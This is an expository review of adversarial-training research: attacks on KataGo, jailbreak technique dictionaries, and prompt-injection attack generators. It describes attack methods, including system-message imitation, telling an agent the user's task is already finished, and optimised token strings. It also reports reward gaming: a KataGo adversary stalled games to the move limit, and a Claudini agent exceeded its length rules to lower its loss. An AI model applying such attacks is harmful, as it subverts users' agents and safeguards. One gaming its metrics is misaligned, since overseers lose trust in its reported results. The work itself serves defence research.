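The first weakness this procedure found was in how KataGo passes. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to set up positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. When they ran the same training against the patched program, the new adversary learned the cyclic attack.

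This adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million visits. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Most amateurs can beat the adversary, and Wang and colleagues count this as evidence against Czarnecki and colleagues' view that cycles become rare among strong players. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand.

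KataGo's self-play had run for about 21,700 GPU-days by then without correcting the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program has little incentive to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. If both sides misjudge rings, neither plays moves that exploit the mistake.

### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring, which Wu added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, as *Adversarial policies in Go* reports, and a later version never lost to it.

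Tseng and colleagues then kept training the old adversary against the defended program. This used 8% as much compute as the defence and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. Its new strategy was only a slight variant of the original.

Wu kept patching KataGo, and the researchers kept training new attacks. Against the December 2023 version, a new cyclic adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary to the training data, and by May its win rate had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a bigger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 293 GPU-days, starting from one that Wang and colleagues had already built, and its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

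The big-ring adversary also won 35% of games against the December version at 65,536 visits, without having trained against it. The adversary trained against that version, for 1,098 GPU-days, won only 27%. The first test had therefore missed a better attack, and the December version was more exploitable than that test had shown.

### The gift attack

Most of these adversaries started as copies of a cyclic adversary, which probably explains why they kept building rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues returned to an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it learned the cyclic attack. They trained it against the December 2023 version for about 1,700 GPU-days, and it learned a new technique.

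In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo would normally capture a stone in return, though even then the gift would gain it nothing. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that Go's superko rule forbids the recapture here because it would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary then secures the key point and revives a group that had looked dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

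The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. It did much worse against deeper searches, probably because the trap is only a few moves long. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games.

Training this adversary also required a change to how games were scored. The adversary learned to drag games out to a limit of 900 moves, when the program scored the unfinished board. It could win this way from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When 59% of games were reaching the limit, Tseng and colleagues began recording them as losses for the adversary, which lowered the share to 22%. They then penalized these games more than any ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped stalling.

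### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the exchange. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, which probably helped it retain its defences against old attacks, much as keeping old opponents did in AlphaStar's league.

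The training worked against the adversaries KataGo had faced. With 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and the final version also beat all the earlier adversaries. But KataGo's win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played badly apart from their one trick.

The ninth adversary trained against the final version of the program, which was not trained further in response. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Counting all its earlier training, it had used 26% as much compute as the defended program.

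The ninth adversary beat all nine versions of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits. These included the versions from rounds five, six and eight, against which earlier adversaries had done poorly. Those adversaries had probably got stuck improving the first attack that partly worked. A developer who stopped after round eight could have mistaken the adversary's low success rate for evidence that KataGo was robust.

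Two further adversaries trained against the final version without access to any of the intermediate versions. The first started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary but learned a cyclic attack in which it leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The second passes for its first few moves and then builds a ring. At 512 visits they won 81% and 91% of games, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%.

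The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original program won 66% of its games against the final defended version.

### Changing the network

Another possible explanation was the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail on a ring that stretches across the board. A transformer can relate every point on the board to every other in a single layer.

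Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch through self-play. With 32,768 visits, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, which is surprising because the adversary loses to amateurs. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took about 410 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer. The experiment shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness, though a deeper transformer might still avoid it.

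*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing the two types lowered the probability of a successful attack to 23.91%, from 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. The test used 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, so these figures measure resistance only to known attacks.

### One technique with many variants

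Apart from the pass and gift attacks, all the new adversaries won by capturing a ring. The rings differed in size and position, and the group inside varied in shape, from a very large group in round two to a small diamond in round nine. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the inside group before losing the ring works as a defence every time. Tseng and colleagues judge that anyone who knew how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

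If coverage means the share of known techniques that appear in training, KataGo's training covered the cyclic attack from the first round. The training still failed because practice against some rings gave too little protection against others. Training on a list of techniques, such as the 397 primitives that Dabas and colleagues extracted from jailbreaks, can replace training on every variant only if the model learns each whole technique from a few examples.

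Wu describes the number of variants as a combinatorial explosion. Whether a group survives can depend on how many empty points each side has left, which of these they share, how large the enclosed spaces are, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. If, for illustration, ten such features had three settings each, there would be $3^{10}=59{,}049$ kinds of ring fight. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, or about 568 per adversary, so training one adversary for each kind would take about 34 million GPU-days, some 800 times the compute used for the May 2024 version of KataGo. Nobody knows the real number of kinds, and training on one presumably helps with some of the others, but the calculation shows how much adversarial training depends on that help.

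The reason the network generalises so poorly is less clear. Wu suggests that it learns rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail when a group loops back on itself to form a ring. For example, Go players judge whether an eye, an enclosed empty point, really protects a group by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can be real. Beginners make the same mistake but learn the exception quickly once somebody explains it. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu adds that KataGo solves similar problems without a large ring but consistently fails when there is one, which suggests that the ring itself causes the error.

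Tseng and colleagues propose finding attacks more efficiently, which would let a factory train against many more of them. They also propose better learning methods, so that the defender learns more from each attack. Other suggestions are to train against a varied population of opponents, or to update the defender while an attacker is still learning. Updating the defender this way changes the threat model, because every adversary in these experiments trained against a frozen target.

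### What the defences achieved

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for the first two versions of KataGo and from Tseng and colleagues for the rest. Compute is the total used to train the adversary, including any adversary it started from, as a share of the total used to train the defender.

| Defender | Adversary | Adversary's win rate, by KataGo's visits | Compute |
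|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big-ring cyclic | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
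| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic, from early checkpoint | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |

More search helped the defended programs considerably. Undefended KataGo lost 72% of its games when searching with ten million visits, while the version trained over nine rounds lost 42% to its strongest known adversary when using less than a hundredth of that search. The December 2023 adversary almost always built the same shape inside its ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had narrowed the range of attacks that worked. New patches took effect faster than the first one. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more compute to find than attacks on undefended KataGo.

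When KataGo searched only 256 visits, however, the adversary from the early checkpoint was winning over 60% of games against the version from the nine rounds after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had needed longer to do as well against undefended KataGo. More search helped, but KataGo still needed more visits to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself playing with 512 visits.

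The compute percentages can mislead about which side has the advantage. They are fractions of all the compute used to train the defender, most of which went to ordinary self-play unrelated to defence. Within the nine rounds, learning to resist the attacks took only 282 GPU-days, while finding them took 18 times as many. On the other hand, the big-ring adversary's 9% includes training done by earlier researchers. Its own training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's total.

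A developer who runs a factory has to supply the compute for both attack and defence. The first eight attacks and all nine defences took about 4,390 GPU-days, and a ninth attack, which took another 1,005, was enough to beat the result. The ninth adversary had the advantage of starting from the factory's own eighth adversary. Two others that started from earlier checkpoints won hardly any games at 4,096 visits, so an outsider without the factory's adversaries might have found the program much harder to beat. But those two may simply have stalled in training, since the ninth adversary shows that a stronger attack existed.

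### KataGo since 2024

Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. With a large enough ring and an unlucky combination of other features, the network can still fail.

In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin began with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). He won the second game by simplifying the position early and protecting his lead. The match tested ordinary playing strength under a handicap, whereas the cyclic adversary can beat KataGo without a head start.

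KataGo also released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks. The earlier transformer played at the level of top professionals but lost most of its games to a cyclic adversary, so stronger play alone is little evidence that the weakness is gone.

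## Jailbreaks: whether new attacks reuse old techniques

The attacks on KataGo were mostly variants of one technique. Jailbreaks look far more varied, since they keep appearing in new wording. But if most of them reuse a limited stock of techniques, a training factory could cover those techniques while generating only a small fraction of the possible texts. Even if old techniques describe the new attacks, this works only if a model trained on those techniques also resists the new attacks.

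### An early attempt: keeping injuries out of stories

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a filter that would catch every injury in a story, even when people were trying to get one past it (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). One language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that a character is injured in the new sentence, and the filter discards the sentence if the probability is above a threshold. An attack succeeds if the filter lets through a sentence with an injury. Attackers could write whatever they liked, whereas attacks on images could change each pixel by at most 8 steps.

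The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased these into another 12,514. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. Labellers judged that about 6,000 of these 18,910 examples described an injury. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

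With the tool, the average time contractors needed to break the classifier rose from 13 minutes for the original to 26 for the final version. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training had probably removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones. The training made no visible difference on ordinary text, where the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a random test set. Both used a strict threshold of about 0.2%, at which they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

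Later that year, the team wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the classifier was not robust and that the original announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher had written a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

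dmz suggests several reasons. The instructions rewarded contractors for pushing the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier never trained on the blatant kind. Many contractors also found a simple tactic and used it over and over, much as an automated generator does in mode collapse. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which gave contractors little reason to change tactics. Much of the measured gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of these particular attacks. dmz doesn't count the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because better choices might have given a better result. But 18,910 examples can evidently contain rather few techniques.

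### Compressing 16,901 descriptions

To count the techniques, Dabas and colleagues first had a language model describe those used in each attack from the 32 papers they studied, which date from November 2022 to November 2024. One description might be that a prompt poses as academic research, and another that it asks for the answer as a computer program. The model produced 16,901 descriptions.

Lists like this are full of near-duplicates, and some descriptions blend several techniques. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, who adapted the method to attacks on agents, explain how it deals with both problems. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. Sparse dictionary learning then looks for a much smaller collection of lists, the primitives, from which it can approximately rebuild all the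 others:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\sum_{k,j}|\Gamma_{kj}|\qquad\text{with}\quad \lVert d_k\rVert_2\le 1 .$$

Each column of $X$ is one description, and each column $d_k$ of the dictionary $D$ is one primitive. The entry $\Gamma_{kj}$ is the amount of primitive $k$ in description $j$. For example, if an attacker poses as a professor requesting a program, the prompt's description might be 0.8 of an "academic authority" primitive plus 0.5 of a "write it as code" primitive.

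The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second adds up the sizes of all the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, so each description uses only a few primitives. With a larger $\alpha$, each description uses fewer primitives and is rebuilt less accurately. The limit on the length of $d_k$ prevents the program from shrinking the second term just by making the primitives larger and the amounts smaller.

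At this stage a primitive is only a column of numbers. The method finds the few original descriptions that best rebuild the column, and a language model uses them to write a name, a definition and an example. The last step merges primitives with nearly identical definitions. The final count of about 397 depends on choices such as the merging rule, and a looser rule would have given fewer.

### Explaining attacks published later

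To test the dictionary on an attack published after its cut-off in August 2024, a language model first describes the techniques in the attack, as before. The method then rebuilds each description from the existing primitives:

$$\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert x-D\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_k|\gamma_k| .$$

Here $x$ is the new description and $D$ no longer changes. A good fit between the numbers isn't enough, because loosely related primitives can get some weight even when the technique is new. So a language model reads the attack together with the definitions of the primitives that have the largest weights. It rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the way the attack works. The average of these ratings is the explainability score. (In prompt injection, He and colleagues used the same score to detect attackers that had stopped finding new techniques.)

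As the dictionary included more earlier attacks, the score for later ones rose, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. Rebuilding a later technique took five to seven old primitives on average. Dabas and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign that attacks are becoming less novel.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the average can hide the attacks that matter most. Suppose nine attacks score 4.7 and a tenth, which works in an entirely new way, scores 1. The average is 4.33, which is where the curve levelled off, yet an attacker needs only the tenth. The plateau is also below 5. The gap could come from noise in the grading or from techniques that no number of older papers would explain.

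Five to seven is also a fairly large number of primitives, and with 397 to choose from, combinations of that size can describe a great many attacks. An attack can therefore be new even if all its primitives are familiar. The score does show that later attacks had much in common with earlier ones, but it is weaker evidence that a defender would have thought to try the particular combination.

### Training on combinations

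Dabas and colleagues therefore trained models on the combinations, a method they call Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). They rewrote harmful requests using varied sets of primitives, then trained two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, to resist the rewritten requests. This improved the models' resistance to unseen jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation.

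Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, stayed low. The ASCoT model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on most families of attack, with a similar rate of over-refusal. That is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the tests used attacks that other people had already written.

Dabas and colleagues conclude that resisting new attacks depends mainly on covering more techniques, not just adding data. They also found that models needed to train on prompts combining several primitives, not just prompts using one, to resist the more elaborate attacks.

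An experiment by an overlapping group of researchers makes it possible to measure the benefit of variety. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded a language model's internal activity as it read each one. Prompts with quite different wording often produced similar activity. This suggests that a list of techniques described in words may not match the differences that affect the model, though part of the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, where points can overlap even if they are far apart in other dimensions.

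They then chose small training sets either at random or by a method that spread the set out. This method reduced the activity for each prompt to 25 numbers and repeatedly added the prompt farthest from those already chosen. After training on 100 jailbreaks, the model refused 498 of 2,000 test attacks with the spread-out set and 461 with the random set. On a second test of 2,000 attacks, made by combining primitives, it refused 940 with the spread-out set and 905 with the random set.

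The spread-out sets did better than the random sets at every size from 50 to 100, but always by less than two percentage points. The number of examples mattered far more. Going from 50 to 100 random jailbreaks raised refusals on the first test from 125 to 461. On that test, 80 spread-out examples did exactly as well as 90 random ones. On the second test, at the larger sizes, choosing spread-out examples helped only as much as adding two or three random ones.

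This result probably understates the benefit of coverage for a real factory, because a random sample from 32 papers is already varied, while a generator in mode collapse might produce a hundred versions of the same attack. But the result does not suggest that a developer can substitute variety for quantity, at least with training sets this small.

### What 400 primitives leave out

Rounding 397 up to 400, the number of combinations is

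$$\binom{400}{2}=79{,}800,\qquad \binom{400}{5}\approx 8\times10^{10}.$$

Both numbers are tiny compared with the $10^{100}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. At a thousand attacks a second, a more realistic rate than a billion, a factory could test all the pairs in 80 seconds and all the sets of five in about two and a half years.

An attack is more than a set of primitives. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a methodology for ranking the safeguards of AI models, distinguishes composites from variants. A composite specifies which primitives an attack contains and how they are arranged. A variant also specifies the details a tester needs to run the attack, such as which of several data formats to use.

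Five primitives can go in 120 different orders, so the $8\times10^{10}$ sets become about $10^{13}$ composites, and the time the factory needs rises from two and a half years to more than three centuries. If each primitive came in ten versions, every composite would have $10^5$ variants, and the factory would need about 30 million years to cover all $10^{18}$. An attacker could also use each variant with any number of harmful requests, at the start of a conversation or after twenty innocent turns.

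Some of this growth adds no new attacks, because reordering primitives often makes no difference and many sets of primitives make no sense. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, some primitives carry the harmful request, while others only support it (a persona, for example) or disguise it. Five supporting primitives without a request are not an attack. So nobody knows how many combinations a factory would have to test.

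As with KataGo's rings, training on a few arrangements is enough only if it carries over to the others, regardless of the wording or the earlier conversation. ASCoT's results suggest it does to some extent.

### Old techniques against new defences

None of the attacks that tested the dictionary had to beat a model trained on it. As long as old techniques keep working, attackers have little reason to invent new ones, and researchers build on papers they have read. The reuse that Dabas and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to weak defences as to how few techniques exist. A better test would let attackers search for ways to break a model trained on the primitives.

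Nasr and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 12 published defences described earlier, which did not include ASCoT. Each attacker proposed an attack, ran it, scored the result and used the score to propose the next. Some used the model's gradients, and some trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. Others evolved a population of attacks, with a language model suggesting the mutations. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

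Three of the defences train a model on known attacks, much as a training factory would: MetaSecAlign, which failed in 96% of cases; StruQ, which also defends against prompt injection; and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Most of its successful attacks used an old technique, imitating messages from the system.

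Defences of other kinds did little better. Three of them add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text, and adaptive search beat each of these more than 95% of the time. Filters that screen for attacks mostly failed over 90% of the time, although one, PIGuard, held the rate to 71%. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden request to see whether planted text is controlling its actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with it. (These rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences.)

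For defences that add wording to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. They also stress that they used existing attack ideas and did not need a fundamentally new one. This is good evidence that attackers reuse old techniques, and also evidence that reuse is enough to beat the defences. The search found wordings and arrangements that the defences failed to stop, even though a person could have named the technique immediately.

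ASCoT might have held up better, since it trains on combinations chosen for their variety. But Circuit Breakers was also designed to resist unseen jailbreaks, and it failed every time. Until someone runs an adaptive search against a model trained on the primitives, the model's results on later published attacks are best read as an upper limit on its robustness.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

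Designing adaptive attacks used to require experts. *Claudini* (2026) reports on AI agents that write the attack algorithms themselves. The agents started with 33 existing methods from the GCG family, which search for a short string of tokens that forces a model to give a chosen answer. In each round, an agent read the results so far, wrote a new version of the search and ran it on a fixed amount of compute. A typical run went through about 100 versions.

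One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 harmful requests the agent had not seen, the best existing method got 48% past the model. The agent's best algorithm got 80% past it, and a second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different algorithm.

Another algorithm did even better against a model that the agents hadn't used to develop it. They developed it on three unrelated models, where the task was only to force the model to output random strings of tokens. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, it succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82% even after automatic tuning. The algorithm still had to search for new strings for the new target, but nobody had to redesign it.

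The agents mostly merged parts of published algorithms and adjusted the settings. Their few new ideas were ways to get a stuck search moving again. Access to the old methods was crucial. With the full library, Claude Opus 4.6's best algorithm reached a training loss of 0.12 (lower is better), compared with 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. So the algorithms that produce attacks reuse old techniques, as the attacks themselves do, and there too recombining old parts was enough to beat the previous best.

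This kind of attack also shows a limit of counting by technique. A dictionary could list "add an optimised string" as a single primitive, but the strings used against MetaSecAlign were 20 tokens long, so that entry would cover about $10^{100}$ texts. Training on a few thousand of them would count as covering the technique, but would give little reason to think that the model could resist a new string.

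Agents can also waste a factory's effort. Late in one run against the OpenAI model, the agent began gaming its score by making the string longer than the rules allowed and restarting from its best earlier result. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks worked no better on requests kept out of the run. A factory that judged its generator only by training loss would have counted this as progress.

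All of these algorithms need the target model's gradients. An attacker can get these if the model's parameters are public, but normally can't if the model is available only through a company's website. *Claudini* therefore does not describe its results as a sharp increase in the danger from jailbreaks, but it argues that any new defence should have to survive this kind of automated search.

Some commercial systems have become much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. The ranking covers safeguards as a whole, which can include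 filters outside the model, so the results can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. FAR.AI's list of jailbreaks also excludes what it calls dynamic jailbreaks, which are powerful but often more complex and expensive. It leaves those for a later version.

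## Prompt injection: when a larger collection of attacks trained a weaker defence

Refusing the request can protect a chatbot from a jailbreak, but it rarely helps an agent against prompt injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the attack sits in an e-mail or web page that the agent has to read to fulfil it. A well-defended agent ignores the planted instruction and still finishes the user's task. *SoK* counts about $10^{250}$ possible 50-token injections, so developers again rely on a generator.

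In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues tested whether the obvious measure of an attack generator, its number of successful attacks, predicts how good a defence those attacks will train. In most of their comparisons, the generator with more successful attacks trained the weaker defence.

### The test

They compared two generators, both language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the generator of the same name. For each task, the generator writes a group of injections, and training makes it more likely to write injections like those that worked.

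Each generator trained for 250 steps on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a set of simulated jobs in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task pairs a user's goal with an attacker's goal. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. He and colleagues kept every injection that worked at any point.

They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy what it did when the same task contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. With two models, this gave four settings in which to compare the generators.

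The final test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the turns of a conversation. TAP and a genetic search adapt to the defended model, each making about 250 attempts per task. Running both searches on the 420 AgentDojo tasks used for fixed attacks could take 209,160 agent runs per model, so He et al. chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. Because these tasks were known to be vulnerable, the attack success rate over all 420 could be quite different.

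### More attacks, weaker defence

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's collection, the most successful of the three test attacks hijacked the model on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

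PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in both Llama settings. The exception was supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, where the worst-case rate was 12.5% after training on PISmith's attacks and 15% after training on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in ten, according to a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks: 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6 in the exception. If each of the four comparisons were a coin toss, the larger collection would do worse in at least three of them almost a third of the time. The experiment is therefore weak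 evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse, but better evidence for He and colleagues' conclusion that a higher success rate in the factory does not guarantee a stronger defence.

An agent that often gives up is harder to hijack, which may also explain part of the difference on Qwen3-4B. With no attack present, the original model completed 60 of 97 AgentDojo tasks. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59, and the safer model, trained on RL-Hammer's, completed 53. On Llama, however, training on RL-Hammer's attacks left the model both safer and more useful. Supervised fine-tuning made Llama much less useful, cutting the number of tasks it completed from 39 to 15 or 16.

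### How a generator gets stuck

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse. Both generators learn by comparing each injection with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if injection $i$ worked and 0 if it failed, $\bar r$ is the group's average, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes injections with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. PISmith writes 16 injections per group. If only one works, its $A_i$ is about 3.9, while each failure gets about $-0.26$, so training pushes the generator strongly towards injections like the successful one. If all 16 work, every $A_i$ is zero and this part of the training changes nothing. A successful injection gets the same reward whether its technique is new or old.

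A generator can therefore raise its success rate by applying the same few techniques to more tasks. One technique is to tell the agent that the user's task is already finished. An agent trained on thousands of versions of that claim may learn to ignore it but remain vulnerable to every other technique.

Both generators had safeguards against repetition. PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the generator's choice of each token is. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a limit, and its weight depends on the average success rate:

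$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\quad\text{for }\bar r<\tau$$

Above the threshold $\tau$, the weight stays at its minimum, $\beta_{\text{base}}$. Yin and colleagues wanted to break strong defences, where a generator can get stuck on one lucky success before it has found a method that works reliably. Exploring while attacks fail and stopping once they succeed makes sense for that purpose, but it works poorly for collecting varied training data, because the pressure to explore fades just when the generator has found a technique to repeat.

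For RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues tried rewarding injections for differing from one another in their wording or their embeddings. The generator learned to earn the reward by changing capitalisation, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, without changing the attack technique. Comparing whole texts is unreliable even without such tricks, because two injections can look different merely because they mention different e-mail addresses or account numbers.

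*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports the same problem in jailbreaks. It compared a generator that had no entropy mechanism with two that had different ones. The first generator and one of the others almost always presented the harmful request as part of a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing. On manual inspection, neither mechanism had restored much variety.

### Technique coverage levels off

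To test this explanation, He and colleagues used dictionary learning after every 25 steps of each generator's training to extract primitives from all its successful attacks so far. They then measured how well these primitives explained the ChatInject attacks, using the explainability score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a generator kept discovering useful techniques, its primitives should explain unseen attacks increasingly well.

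RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell slowly after the first two intervals, even as its collection of attacks grew.

Adding attacks to a collection can't remove a technique from it, so a falling score must partly reflect how the method works. The dictionary holds a limited number of primitives, and He and colleagues suggest that frequent techniques may crowd out rare ones. The score then depends on the mixture of attacks as well as on which techniques appear. That may still be useful, since a model trained on the collection also sees mostly the frequent techniques. But the test covers only one family of unseen attacks, and nobody has checked the scores the language model assigns against human judgement.

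In an earlier paper from the same group, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how this repetition affects a defender. They found that RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B clustered around two templates, and they trained the model on these attacks together with a set of fixed ones. Across five other families of fixed attack, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Two of the five families use RL-Hammer's templates, which may account for much of the average improvement.

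### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE changes what the generator earns. In addition to the usual reward for success, each injection receives

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and $E$ is the explainability score under the current dictionary. A successful attack that the known techniques explain almost completely, with $E=0.9$, earns an extra 0.1. One that they barely explain, with $E=0.2$, earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing extra, so the generator can't profit from writing nonsense. Changing capital letters doesn't help either, because the technique remains the same.

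The dictionary has to grow during training. If it never changed, the generator could find one missing technique and repeat it forever. If it covered only recent attacks, the generator could return to older techniques that had been dropped. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps from the earlier records plus new successes with a score below 0.5. *CoFiBreak* (2026) uses a related reward for jailbreaks, but it favours techniques that are rare within the current group of attacks. That comparison alone would not stop a generator from returning to an old technique.

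The table gives the results for all three generators. The last two columns show the number of test tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three test attacks worked.

| Model | Generator | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
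| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
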